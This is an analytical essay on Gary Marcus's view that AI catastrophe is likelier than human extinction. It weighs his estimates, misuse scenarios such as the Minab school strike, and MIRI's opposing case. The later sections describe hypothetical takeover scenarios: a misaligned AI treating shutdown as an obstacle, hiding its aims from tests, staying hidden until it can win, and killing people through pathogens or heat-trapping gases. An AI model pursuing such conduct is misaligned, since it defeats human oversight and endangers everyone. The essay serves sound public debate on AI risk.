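# Gary Marcus's view that AI catastrophe is likelier than human extinction

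## What Marcus claims and why he thinks extinction is improbable

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who has long criticized the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He founded the machine learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. In May 2023, he testified on AI before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

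Some AI researchers, including several who build the most advanced systems, believe AI could kill every human. Marcus thinks this is very improbable. But he thinks AI could well cause a disaster that kills a great many people, and he wants serious regulation to prevent one. He therefore argues both against colleagues who dismiss AI risk altogether and against those who expect AI to cause human extinction.

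### The claim and its terms

In this debate, extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk (x-risk) also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of control to AI that leaves people alive. X-risk proponents, many of whom Marcus calls "Doomers", hold that existential risk from AI is large enough to demand urgent action. Their scenarios usually start from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work, and from misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

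P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends humanity. Some people also count a permanent loss of human control as doom, even if nobody dies. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus used the term narrowly, to mean the chance that humans go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years". He also introduced his own term, p(catastrophe), for the chance of an incident that kills "(say) one percent or more of the population".

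Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion, so Marcus's one percent threshold is about 83 million deaths. Marcus estimated that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, so the smallest catastrophe by his definition would be ten times as deadly. The definition covers a very wide range, from an incident that killed 83 million people to one that left a few thousand survivors on remote islands. Only this definition allows a comparison with extinction, but Marcus doesn't always keep to it. Later in the same essay he wrote that "you can have catastrophe without mass death", and his example was a world in which the poor get cheap, error-prone AI tutors while the rich hire human ones.

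An event that kills everyone kills more than one percent, so every extinction is also a catastrophe, and catastrophe can never be the less likely of the two. Taken literally, then, the claim that AI catastrophe is likelier than AI extinction costs nothing. Somebody who feared neither could accept it. The substance lies in how far apart Marcus puts them: he holds that nearly all the catastrophes AI might cause would leave survivors. In symbols,

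p(extinction) = p(catastrophe) × p(extinction | catastrophe)

where the upright bar reads "given", so that the last term is the probability that a catastrophe, if one comes, kills everyone. Marcus believes that this last term is very small.

In July 2025, Marcus gave extinction a 3% chance. The chance of catastrophe this implies depends on how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone. For illustration, with invented figures, if that likelihood is one in ten, catastrophe has a 30% chance, and if it is one in four, catastrophe has a 12% chance. Since the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 100%, anyone who gives extinction a 3% chance must also accept at least a 3% chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill everyone.

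Marcus seems never to have put a figure on p(catastrophe). In 2023 he wrote that it "seems a lot higher" than the chance of extinction, and in July 2025 he recalled having thought catastrophe likely. He said that any confidence interval for biological catastrophe would have to be broad. He clearly considers catastrophe likelier than extinction, but a reader cannot tell whether he puts its chance at 10% or 60%.

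Most public discussion, Marcus observed, concerns p(doom | superintelligence), the chance of doom given that superintelligence exists. He wanted people to care about p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption), which he thought mattered whatever they made of the first probability. This was partly because he worried more about "mediocre AI", his name for unreliable software with wide access to the outside world, than about machines too clever to control. The second probability covers every catastrophe that happens in a world with widespread AI, including wars and pandemics that would have happened anyway. To isolate AI's share, Marcus would have had to subtract the chance of catastrophe in a world without widespread AI, which he did not attempt.

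### Why he expects survivors

Marcus has given several reasons for thinking extinction improbable, in essays and interviews, and they do not all cover the same danger. The most basic is that literal extinction would mean killing "every human in every nook and cranny on earth", as he put it in 2023, which is hard even for somebody who is trying. He also cited genetic diversity in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, a July 2025 essay. He did not explain the point, but presumably some people would be resistant to a pathogen that killed most others. He nearly always mentions human resourcefulness too, which would matter after the initial disaster, when survivors had to isolate themselves, find food and improvise.

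Marcus cited known disasters as evidence that extinction is improbable. Covid, terrible as it was, "didn't come remotely close to killing us all". A nuclear war would kill a very large number of people and set civilization back immensely, but he doubted that it would kill literally everyone. These comparisons bear strongly on accidents and on human attackers with limited means. They bear much less on an opponent that keeps pursuing the survivors, since neither a virus nor a nuclear exchange does that.

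Marcus wrote in July 2025 that he had thought AI malice unlikely, "at least any time soon", and that many extinction scenarios had always struck him as contrived. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything in the universe into them, including humans. In an undated interview with Big Think, he argued that a machine able to chase people down for the metal in their bodies would need a great deal of common sense, and that common sense combined with a basic rule against harming humans could prevent that behavior. He added that machines had never shown any interest in such things.

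His 2023 essay is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. In it, he criticized Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, for assuming that humans will always set the agenda for their machines. Marcus replied that everyone wants to build AI that does not dominate, but nobody knows whether they can. Asked whether very smart machines would try to dominate, he answered that "we haven't a clue". His reasoning therefore supports only a claim about the next few years, while his definition of p(doom) covers a hundred years.

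Marcus worries more about people misusing AI than about malicious machines. But he wrote that most such attacks, for instance by people who make biological weapons at home, "could eventually be stopped", perhaps after a lot of damage but nowhere near the end of humanity. He did not say who would stop them or how, so this is more a judgement than an argument. Earlier, in 2023, he was a little less sure, and described novel toxins made by bad actors "in ways that go awry" as an already "faintly imaginable" route to extinction.

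Marcus (2026) made his most recent argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, an essay of 10 September. He accepted for the sake of discussion that machines could be superintelligent, want to take over and be impossible to shut off. His opponents, he argued, would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he had never seen anyone from that camp do so "with nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knew was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its account of how the killing would happen weak. He has made this complaint since at least June 2023, when he told an interviewer that the scenarios were "not that concrete".

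Marcus had already answered this argument well in 2023, when he wrote that his inability, "sitting on my couch", to think of a compelling way for machines to kill everyone did not mean that it would not happen. Arguments from poverty of the imagination have a bad record. Some people could not imagine heavier-than-air flight, others could not imagine nuclear weapons, and he doubted that anyone in 1990 had foreseen social networks with a billion users. This caveat barely weakens the point about dispersal, which rests on where people live, but it does weaken the demand for a described route to extinction. The lack of a known route is some evidence against extinction when capable people have spent years looking for one, but it is weak support for an estimate near zero over a century.

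All of these reasons concern only extinction. Billions of scattered, diverse and resourceful people could survive but lose control of their future to AI. Anyone who counts that as doom can accept everything Marcus has written about survival and still have a high p(doom).

### From a thought experiment to "vanishingly unlikely"

The first number Marcus published was 1%, and it was hardly an estimate. In late March 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton voiced his fears about AI in public. Marcus amplified them with a thought experiment on Twitter that used the figure, and hundreds of people responded, including Elon Musk. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from the same week, Marcus explained that the number "was just a thought experiment. But it's not 0%". He was answering a question about a range of outcomes, from AI-assisted terrorism to nuclear war and the deliberate spread of pathogens worse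 than Covid. In many of these, a great many people die but humanity survives, so it would be a mistake to read the 1% as a p(doom) that he later tripled.

CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a global pause in AI development. He did not sign the one-sentence statement, published about two months later with Altman among the signatories, that called for reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI. In early June he told the news agency AFP that the existential threat might for now be "overblown", and that he worried more about companies building systems they could not control very well. He could see a false accusation against Russia escalating into nuclear war, but said of extinction, "I don't know."

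The phrase "vanishingly unlikely" first appears in the *p(doom)* essay, which Marcus wrote after the Senate hearing, and he qualified it with "perhaps". In the same essay, he saw "no solid argument that the number is zero", and none that the danger was negligible. He can consistently hold both views if he thinks the risk is tiny but doesn't trust that judgment, though they don't amount to an estimate.

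Marcus had dropped the "perhaps" by May 2025, when he debated Liron Shapira, the host of a podcast about AI extinction. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the notes for the episode, frames the dispute as one between a p(doom) of about 50% and one of less than 1%. Two months later, Marcus recalled that at the time of the debate catastrophe had seemed likely to him and outright doom vanishingly unlikely.

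### Grok 4 and the rise to 3%

Musk's launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 changed Marcus's mind. Grok 4 is a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own) from Musk's company xAI. Musk told the audience that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus took this as a near-admission that Musk did not know how to control his own AI and would go ahead regardless.

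Grok made matters worse over the same days by producing antisemitic text, some of it admiring Hitler, and descriptions of sexual violence, which xAI could not stop. xAI attributed the Hitler episode to a few small changes. Marcus inferred that the company relied mainly on trial and error for alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He did not blame the technology alone, because most other major models showed these tendencies only when users worked hard to bring them out. He thought xAI had either skipped the safety checks that had become standard before a release or done them poorly. While he was drafting the essay, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Defense Department had begun to use Grok.

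From this he worked out how a catastrophe could happen, listing eleven things that one might need "to really screw up the planet". Most describe a person with global reach, influence over what people read and hear, devoted followers, leverage over governments, staff in many countries and a desire for military contracts. Such a person can place an AI almost anywhere. If the person's company controls that AI badly, its faults will affect weapons, vehicles, government offices and, under Musk's plans, tens of billions of robots. If the person is also impulsive, scorns convention and is malicious or at least recklessly indifferent, warning signs will not stop the rollout. Marcus thought Musk fitted the whole description, and almost no regulation stood in the way.

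Only two of the eleven items concern the AI itself, and one of those is that it need not be very smart. Marcus therefore came to take extinction more seriously for different reasons from most x-risk proponents. His were concentrated power and poor engineering, neither of which requires superintelligence. He raised his estimate of the risk to "maybe 3%", which he called much higher than a month before.

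But the mechanism is a better argument for catastrophe than for extinction. The essay ends with the fear that an AI could cause "significant harm to the world", a phrase Altman had used at the Senate hearing, and that is far less than killing everyone. Marcus did not explain how a badly controlled fleet of robots would find the last people on remote islands, though he demanded that kind of explanation from others fourteen months later. The 3% figure seems to reflect his loss of confidence in the people who run AI companies more than a worked-out path to extinction.

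Marcus, who was "still betting on Team Human", gave several reasons for keeping the number low. He put the chance that Musk would get a billion robots out within the decade near zero, and not much higher for the decade after. He also thought Musk's political capital was shrinking. Grok was a long way from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, and was hardly smart enough to plan world domination. He thought there was still time to prepare. Officials might stop putting language models into military systems, researchers might find better approaches to alignment, and Musk might return to the caution of 2014, when he warned that AI developers were "summoning the demon". People also remained as dispersed, diverse and resourceful as before.

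He also noted that 3% was lower than the estimates of most people in the industry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton and around 20% from Musk. It also lists 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Marcus's 3% should be treated with the same caution, since he gave no calculation or time horizon for it.

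### September and October 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his first response, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) disagreed with him about timing and thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon. Marcus called Coxon's account of how people at two leading companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)", but he was not endorsing the forecast.

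The essay of 10 September, a day later, was much sharper. Coxon had told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and Marcus denied in his headline that AI would kill all humans by 2030. His case for that narrow claim was strong. By his account, machines were not trying to take over, superintelligence did not exist, and five years is a short time in which to acquire the will, the ability and the means to reach everyone. His objection that nobody has shown a route to annihilation also applies after 2030. But he conceded that superintelligence would "presumably" arrive eventually, and his headline does not cover the rest of the century.

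Marcus's latest figure appears to be the "maybe 3%" from July 2025, but it is hard to say whether he still holds it. In his September essay he writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which is a strange way to describe something with a 3% chance of happening, unless he meant only the version with the 2030 deadline.

Marcus made two statements on 5 October 2026 that show both halves of his position, and neither includes a probability. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he warned on Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on self-policing by companies was not enough. The other statement was a reply to Musk, who had written on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger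 one, and many readers took Musk to mean that humanity's job is to start its successor. Marcus was horrified. In July 2025 he had described Musk as reckless with AI and only mildly concerned about a disaster, but he now feared, in words quoted by Torres, that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines".

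## The catastrophes Marcus expects from unreliable and misused AI

Marcus's July 2025 fear of a reckless man with a badly controlled AI grew out of an older argument. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he objected that much of the writing on AI danger equates it with the danger from superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought language models had little to do with either, and he did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. In the near term, he worried about the software already on the market.

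### Why access matters more than intelligence

Marcus observed that many people who were not geniuses have caused great trouble throughout history. He concluded that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with very little intelligence and a "surplus of ill-deserved access".

The same reasoning applies to what he called mediocre AI. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning that they state falsehoods fluently and confidently. One wrong answer does little damage, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses will appear 10,000 times a day in a system with 100 million daily uses. When a model has access to outside systems, its errors can also lead to wrong actions, such as a mistaken payment or a deleted file, often before anyone has checked them. Marcus pointed to Adept, a start-up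 that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, despite their known unreliability.

He also feared deliberate misuse. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's observation that a language model had tricked a person into solving a Captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The model in that example was competent, as criminals would want, whereas accidents come from AI that works badly. As AI improves, each use should become less likely to end in an accident, but AI also becomes more useful to attackers. Progress since 2023 has therefore not simply made his worry out of date, though "mediocre" now describes only the AI behind the accidents he feared.

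Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, asked Marcus where AI ranked among the world's dangers. Marcus thought the ranking hardly mattered. He argued that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer, and that AI might speed up other dangers on the list, including pandemics and rogue nuclear launches. In most of his scenarios, AI makes an older kind of disaster easier to start.

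### From a market bet to a war

His best-known scenario appears in a parenthesis in the 2023 essay *p(doom)*. In it, bad actors bet on a fall in the stock market and use AI to shut down the power grid and the internet in the United States. The US wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into a physical war. Marcus did not say what AI would do at each step, but readers can roughly infer which steps depend on it.

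| Step | What AI adds | What people must do or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals bet that share prices will fall | Nothing essential | Decide to profit from a disaster |
| They shut down the grid and the internet | Finds software flaws and writes deceptive messages, so that a small group can attempt what once took a large one | Leave weaknesses in vital systems |
| The US blames Russia | Perhaps some fake evidence | Misread the evidence, or act before they have it |
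| The two countries escalate to war | Little, unless commanders rely on it for advice | Choose to retaliate, on both sides |

Only the attack depends much on AI, and a skilled team could attempt it without AI. Human misjudgments then turn the crime into a war. Better forensic work and a telephone line between the two capitals might prevent those misjudgments, but a perfectly obedient AI would not.

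A scenario like this is also unlikely, because every step has to happen. If a successful attack had a one in ten chance of leading the US to blame the wrong country, and that mistake had a one in ten chance of leading to war, only one attack in a hundred would end in war, though these figures are invented. Marcus's case depends on there being many such scenarios, because many small risks can add up to a considerable one, and he wrote that he could think of "a LOT" of them. A limited clash between the US and Russia would fall short of his threshold of 83 million deaths, which is roughly the toll of the Second World War. In the version that Marcus gave to AFP, which Jammot (2023) reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, the escalation ends in nuclear war "or something like that".

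### The other routes

Marcus drew his fears about terrorism partly from Europol, the European Union's police agency. In March 2023 it warned that language models could help people commit fraud, impersonate others, spread propaganda and gather information on matters such as financing terrorism. Marcus went much further, fearing that such terrorism, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. A pathogen is probably the most direct route to his threshold, because it spreads by itself and does not depend on a government mistakenly going to war. But causing a pandemic ten times as deadly as Covid would take far more than information about terrorist financing, and he did not explain how a language model would get an attacker through the laboratory work.

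Marcus also worried that armed forces might use language models for "running military strategy". He mentioned this alongside hiring decisions that affect millions of people. In both cases, an institution hands important judgments to software that cannot catch its own errors.

Marcus expected disinformation to cause harm through politics. In an April 2023 talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, he argued that truth and reason would not survive if society kept adopting untrustworthy AI so fast. He told AFP that the people who were better at spreading disinformation would win elections, and might then change the rules and make democracy hard to sustain.

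Some of the harms on his list, such as biased decisions, defamation and cybercrime, need not kill anyone. Marcus agreed with Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, two researchers who study the harm AI does to marginalized people, that the dispossessed would probably suffer most. These harms count towards p(catastrophe) only if they lead to something deadlier. He thought they might, and that they could cause geopolitical instability "even over the next few years". More than three years later, there is some evidence about whether these fears have come true.

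### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the US and Israel went to war with Iran. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir, to choose and plan its strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone imagery with intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed ways to attack it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours.

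One of them was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, records at least 157 dead, most of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime.

There is little dispute that the underlying mistake was in US databases, which listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, years after the school had been walled off from the neighboring base. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst spotted changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected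 to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that human analysts had failed to notice the changes, and argued that AI would probably have caught them by comparing images or searching the internet. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The school went into the system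 with other candidate sites and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, but it later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

These two accounts are compatible, since some people supplied the wrong label and others relied on software to catch it. A third account fits less well. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the strike owed more to haste and less to over-trust in AI than the first two accounts imply.

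It is also unclear whether a language model was involved in choosing the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role. Albergotti describes Claude's job as scanning and summarizing documents. Maven is worse than human analysts at recognizing objects (about 60% accuracy against 84%, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times), but that does not explain the strike, because the missiles in Minab hit the building that the planners had selected.

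The strike supports Marcus's argument about access better than his argument about unreliability, because nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned. Maven gained influence over thousands of strikes and cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left people less time to check. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People could still have relied too heavily on Maven, since someone who approves a recommendation without time to examine it makes the decision only formally. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors when it merely copies existing military tasks.

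But armed forces have made such errors without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Before Minab, the Defense Department had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at the command running the war had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school before the launch. A better-staffed military using the same software might well have spared the school.

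A less famous incident comes closer to the kind of mistake that could start a large war. Torpey reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a special operations analyst's chatbot hallucinated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. A language model supplied this false accusation against a country with nuclear weapons, whereas in Marcus's scenario people reach the false accusation by themselves.

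### Disinformation and the midterm elections

Marcus's forecast that disinformation would win elections is harder to test. Republicans suffered defeats in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and O'Connor reports that both Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war in Iran had probably contributed. So a real event seems to have moved voters, whatever false material was circulating. This is slight evidence against a general rule that the side better at disinformation wins, but it does not refute Marcus, because a national result doesn't show who spread more falsehoods or whether a fake decided a close race.

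### How far these events are from one percent

None of this comes close to Marcus's threshold of 83 million deaths, which would take about half a million strikes as deadly as the one on Minab.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the long run. If, purely for illustration, the chance of one were 30% over a century and spread evenly across it, the chance of seeing one between March 2023 and December 2026 would be a little over 1%. Someone with that estimate should expect no catastrophe in that period. Its absence is stronger evidence against the view that one was likely within that time.

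A disaster like Minab is not strong evidence for a far larger one either. It suggests that an institution can give AI access to important systems and trust it too readily, but it does not show that such failures grow a hundred-thousandfold. Accidents can also prompt repairs, as Palantir's new feature suggests, although armed forces learn more slowly when they keep their investigations secret. To judge how likely a catastrophe is, one would need to know much more about how nuclear powers behave in a crisis and about how much AI helps people make pathogens, a question on which Minab provides almost no evidence.

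### LeCun's objection

Some people think Marcus's worries are unfounded. One computer scientist told him in 2023 that climate change was real and "AI risk" was not. Yann LeCun made a more careful argument that year, which the psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed. As Marcus presents it, LeCun argues that the smartest do not always dominate, so engineers can build AI to resemble a brilliant employee with no wish to take charge, and humans will always set the agenda.

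Marcus accepted the observation about intelligence but called the rest circular, because LeCun assumed the control that is in question. Marcus wrote that LeCun gave no hint of how to build such an obedient assistant and no guarantee that it was possible. He added that LeCun's company, Meta, could not even stop its language models from hallucinating. He also doubted that any big technology company would choose a safer product over a more profitable one.

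The reply exposes a gap in LeCun's argument, but it does not show that machines will take over. Marcus was equally unconvinced by Yudkowsky's opposite claim that superintelligence will dominate by default, which he called "a rather large assumption". LeCun's side could fill the gap by arguing that developers will notice and correct failures of control while they are still small. That argument would no longer be circular, but it would depend on the failures being visible early.

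Even if LeCun is right that humans will set the agenda, this offers little protection against the disasters in this section. Humans set the agenda for the strikes on Iran, for example. Marcus quoted Nirmal Patel, an education technology researcher, who thought the danger depended on the nature of world leaders as well as on the technology. For the same reason, Marcus thought even a controllable superintelligence would carry serious risks, depending on who controlled it.

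## The case that AI could kill everyone, and how it answers Marcus

Marcus thought Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence will dominate by default was a large assumption. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on aligning superintelligence for two decades and is now deeply pessimistic. On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes as ostensibly a joke. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's shorter essay *The Problem* makes much the same case. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively.

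### MIRI's argument

MIRI first argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days could beat any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also enlarge an AI by adding chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. AI that helps with AI research can also speed up its own improvement.

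MIRI adds that once AI can do something, it very soon does it far better than any human. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that this was false of chess, essay writing and coding, and a defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. A slower pace would give people time to study near-human AI, and use it for safety research, before anything stronger arrived. The critic thought three years with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

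Next, MIRI argues that a superintelligence will pursue goals, which does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings, but it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and keeps trying to win. An AI that can finish a long project in an unpredictable world must be similarly persistent. Such an AI would treat a person who wants to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to seek them whatever it ultimately wants.

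MIRI also thinks an AI's goals will probably be wrong. Developers train an AI until its behavior scores well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar. That taste helped people find nutritious food until they invented sweets.

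Testing may not reveal the mistake, because an AI that cannot seize power is in a different situation from one that can. A defender of MIRI's position compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However long people practice on the harmless baby, their methods have to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. The critic agreed that no test removes all the risk, but denied that this makes failure likely, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. He thought the main danger was an AI that deliberately hides its aims, because its test results would look fine until it was too late.

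Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, even if it didn't hate people. It might use up the air, water and sunlight that people depend on, remove humans because they could build a rival superintelligence, or build so much machinery so fast that waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI pictures it as at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, doing about 200 years of thinking in a week. Experiments would slow it down, but MIRI expects it to plan carefully and work with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster tests.

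The probabilities of these steps multiply, so to reach 90% after four steps, each must be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. At 80% each, the result is 41%. That is still a terrible risk, but MIRI's number requires every step to be nearly certain.

### Marcus's review of the book

Marcus reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement* in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a note to his own readers, he summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the book's fears, quotes and answers the review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

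Marcus agreed with more of the book than his headlines suggest. He accepted that AI might go rogue, that the alignment problem is unsolved and very hard, and that superintelligence "might come relatively soon" and could be dangerous. He also allowed that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He then divided the book's argument into three premises and attacked two.

| Premise, as Marcus states it | Marcus's answer | Mowshowitz's reply |
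|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will inevitably come | Mostly agrees | The argument needs only a real possibility that it comes soon |
| Any AI smarter than all humans will inevitably try to eliminate them | Existing AIs have shown no malice | Indifference is enough |
| Humans can do nothing to stop it except not build it | The AI might win a conflict, but people would fight back | A large chance of losing is reason enough not to build it |

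Marcus's version of the argument uses the word "inevitably" three times, which makes it easier to attack. If a superintelligence would probably want resources that people need, and would probably win a conflict over them, extinction could still be likely without being certain. To justify a probability of 3%, Marcus needs reasons to think that the AI would usually lose or usually leave people alone.

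One of Marcus's reasons is that the book's story depends on so many unlikely events in a row that it has "really long odds". In the story, an AI makes biological weapons, blackmails everyone in its way and escapes the authorities' notice. Mowshowitz replied that the AI tries many things at once and has backup plans, so no single failure stops it.

If a hypothetical plan has five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, it succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that could try twenty such plans, each independent of the others, would succeed at least once about 47% of the time. Marcus's argument about catastrophe likewise relies on there being many scenarios. But twenty attacks by one attacker are not independent, because the first failure may alert people and lead them to shut down the computers. The AI's chance of success therefore depends on how many attempts it can make before anyone notices.

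Marcus quoted the Prussian general Moltke, who warned that no plan survives contact with the enemy. In September 2026 Marcus added that people who fear extinction know nothing about how war works. But Moltke's warning applies equally to human defense plans, and the side that thinks faster can replace a failed plan sooner.

Marcus also wished the book had said more about alternatives to language models, including AI with built-in axioms such as avoiding harm to humans. Mowshowitz thought this would fail, and noted that many of Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about how such rules go wrong. MIRI makes the more basic objection that developers do not yet know how to install any rule in an AI so that it holds under all conditions. Marcus accepts that alignment is unsolved, so he has little basis for assuming that developers will learn how.

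### Where Marcus and Shapira parted

The same pattern explains much of the gap between Marcus and Liron Shapira in their May 2025 debate, when Shapira's estimate was about 50% and Marcus's was under 1%. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a record of debates held in June 2026, Shapira rests his case on three claims: godlike AI is coming soon, people will fail to align the first such systems, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. The third claim goes beyond what MIRI argues.

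Marcus broadly shares Shapira's worry about alignment. They disagreed on the other two claims, and neither seems to have persuaded the other. Doom Debates' published notes list segments on AI timelines, whether superintelligence is real, AI that improves itself, and "Humanity's Immune System", which presumably means people's ability to notice a threat and respond. Someone can accept that alignment is unsolved and still have a low p(doom) if they doubt that superintelligence is near and trust people to respond.

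### An enemy that plans for survivors

Marcus argues that humans are hard to wipe out because they live in so many places, but his evidence comes from plagues and wars, neither of which involves pursuing survivors. MIRI imagines a hostile AI that prepares several attacks, stays hidden until it can win, and expects some people to survive the first attack, so past disasters are poor evidence of what such an AI could do.

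MIRI also argues that an AI could kill even widely dispersed people without having to find them, if its factories made the whole planet too hot. But nobody has built the self-replicating machinery that MIRI has in mind, and an AI that depended on power stations and chip factories run by people would destroy itself if it killed the workers too early.

Marcus complains that few people who fear extinction know much about the fields it would involve, and the journalist Josh Marshall agrees with him in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American institute known for its work on defense, have tried to provide that expertise. Their *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the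 climate to kill everyone.

They thought nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, even allowing for fallout and a nuclear winter. A pathogen could come closer, but isolated groups would probably survive, so the AI would have to kill them by other means. They found extinction through climate change harder to rule out, because some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and stay in the air for a very long time. An AI that released enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

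The RAND team could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but could not rule one out. An AI would need to intend extinction, control key physical systems, deceive people for long enough and keep running after its human maintainers had died. These findings support Marcus on plagues and nuclear war, but weaken his complaint that nobody has described a route to extinction with any sophistication. However, the route that involves heating the planet would take time, and people might stop the AI before it finished.

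MIRI would reply that humans cannot predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but it makes MIRI's claim hard to test, because failing to find a way for AI to kill everyone could not count against the claim.

### What forecasters thought

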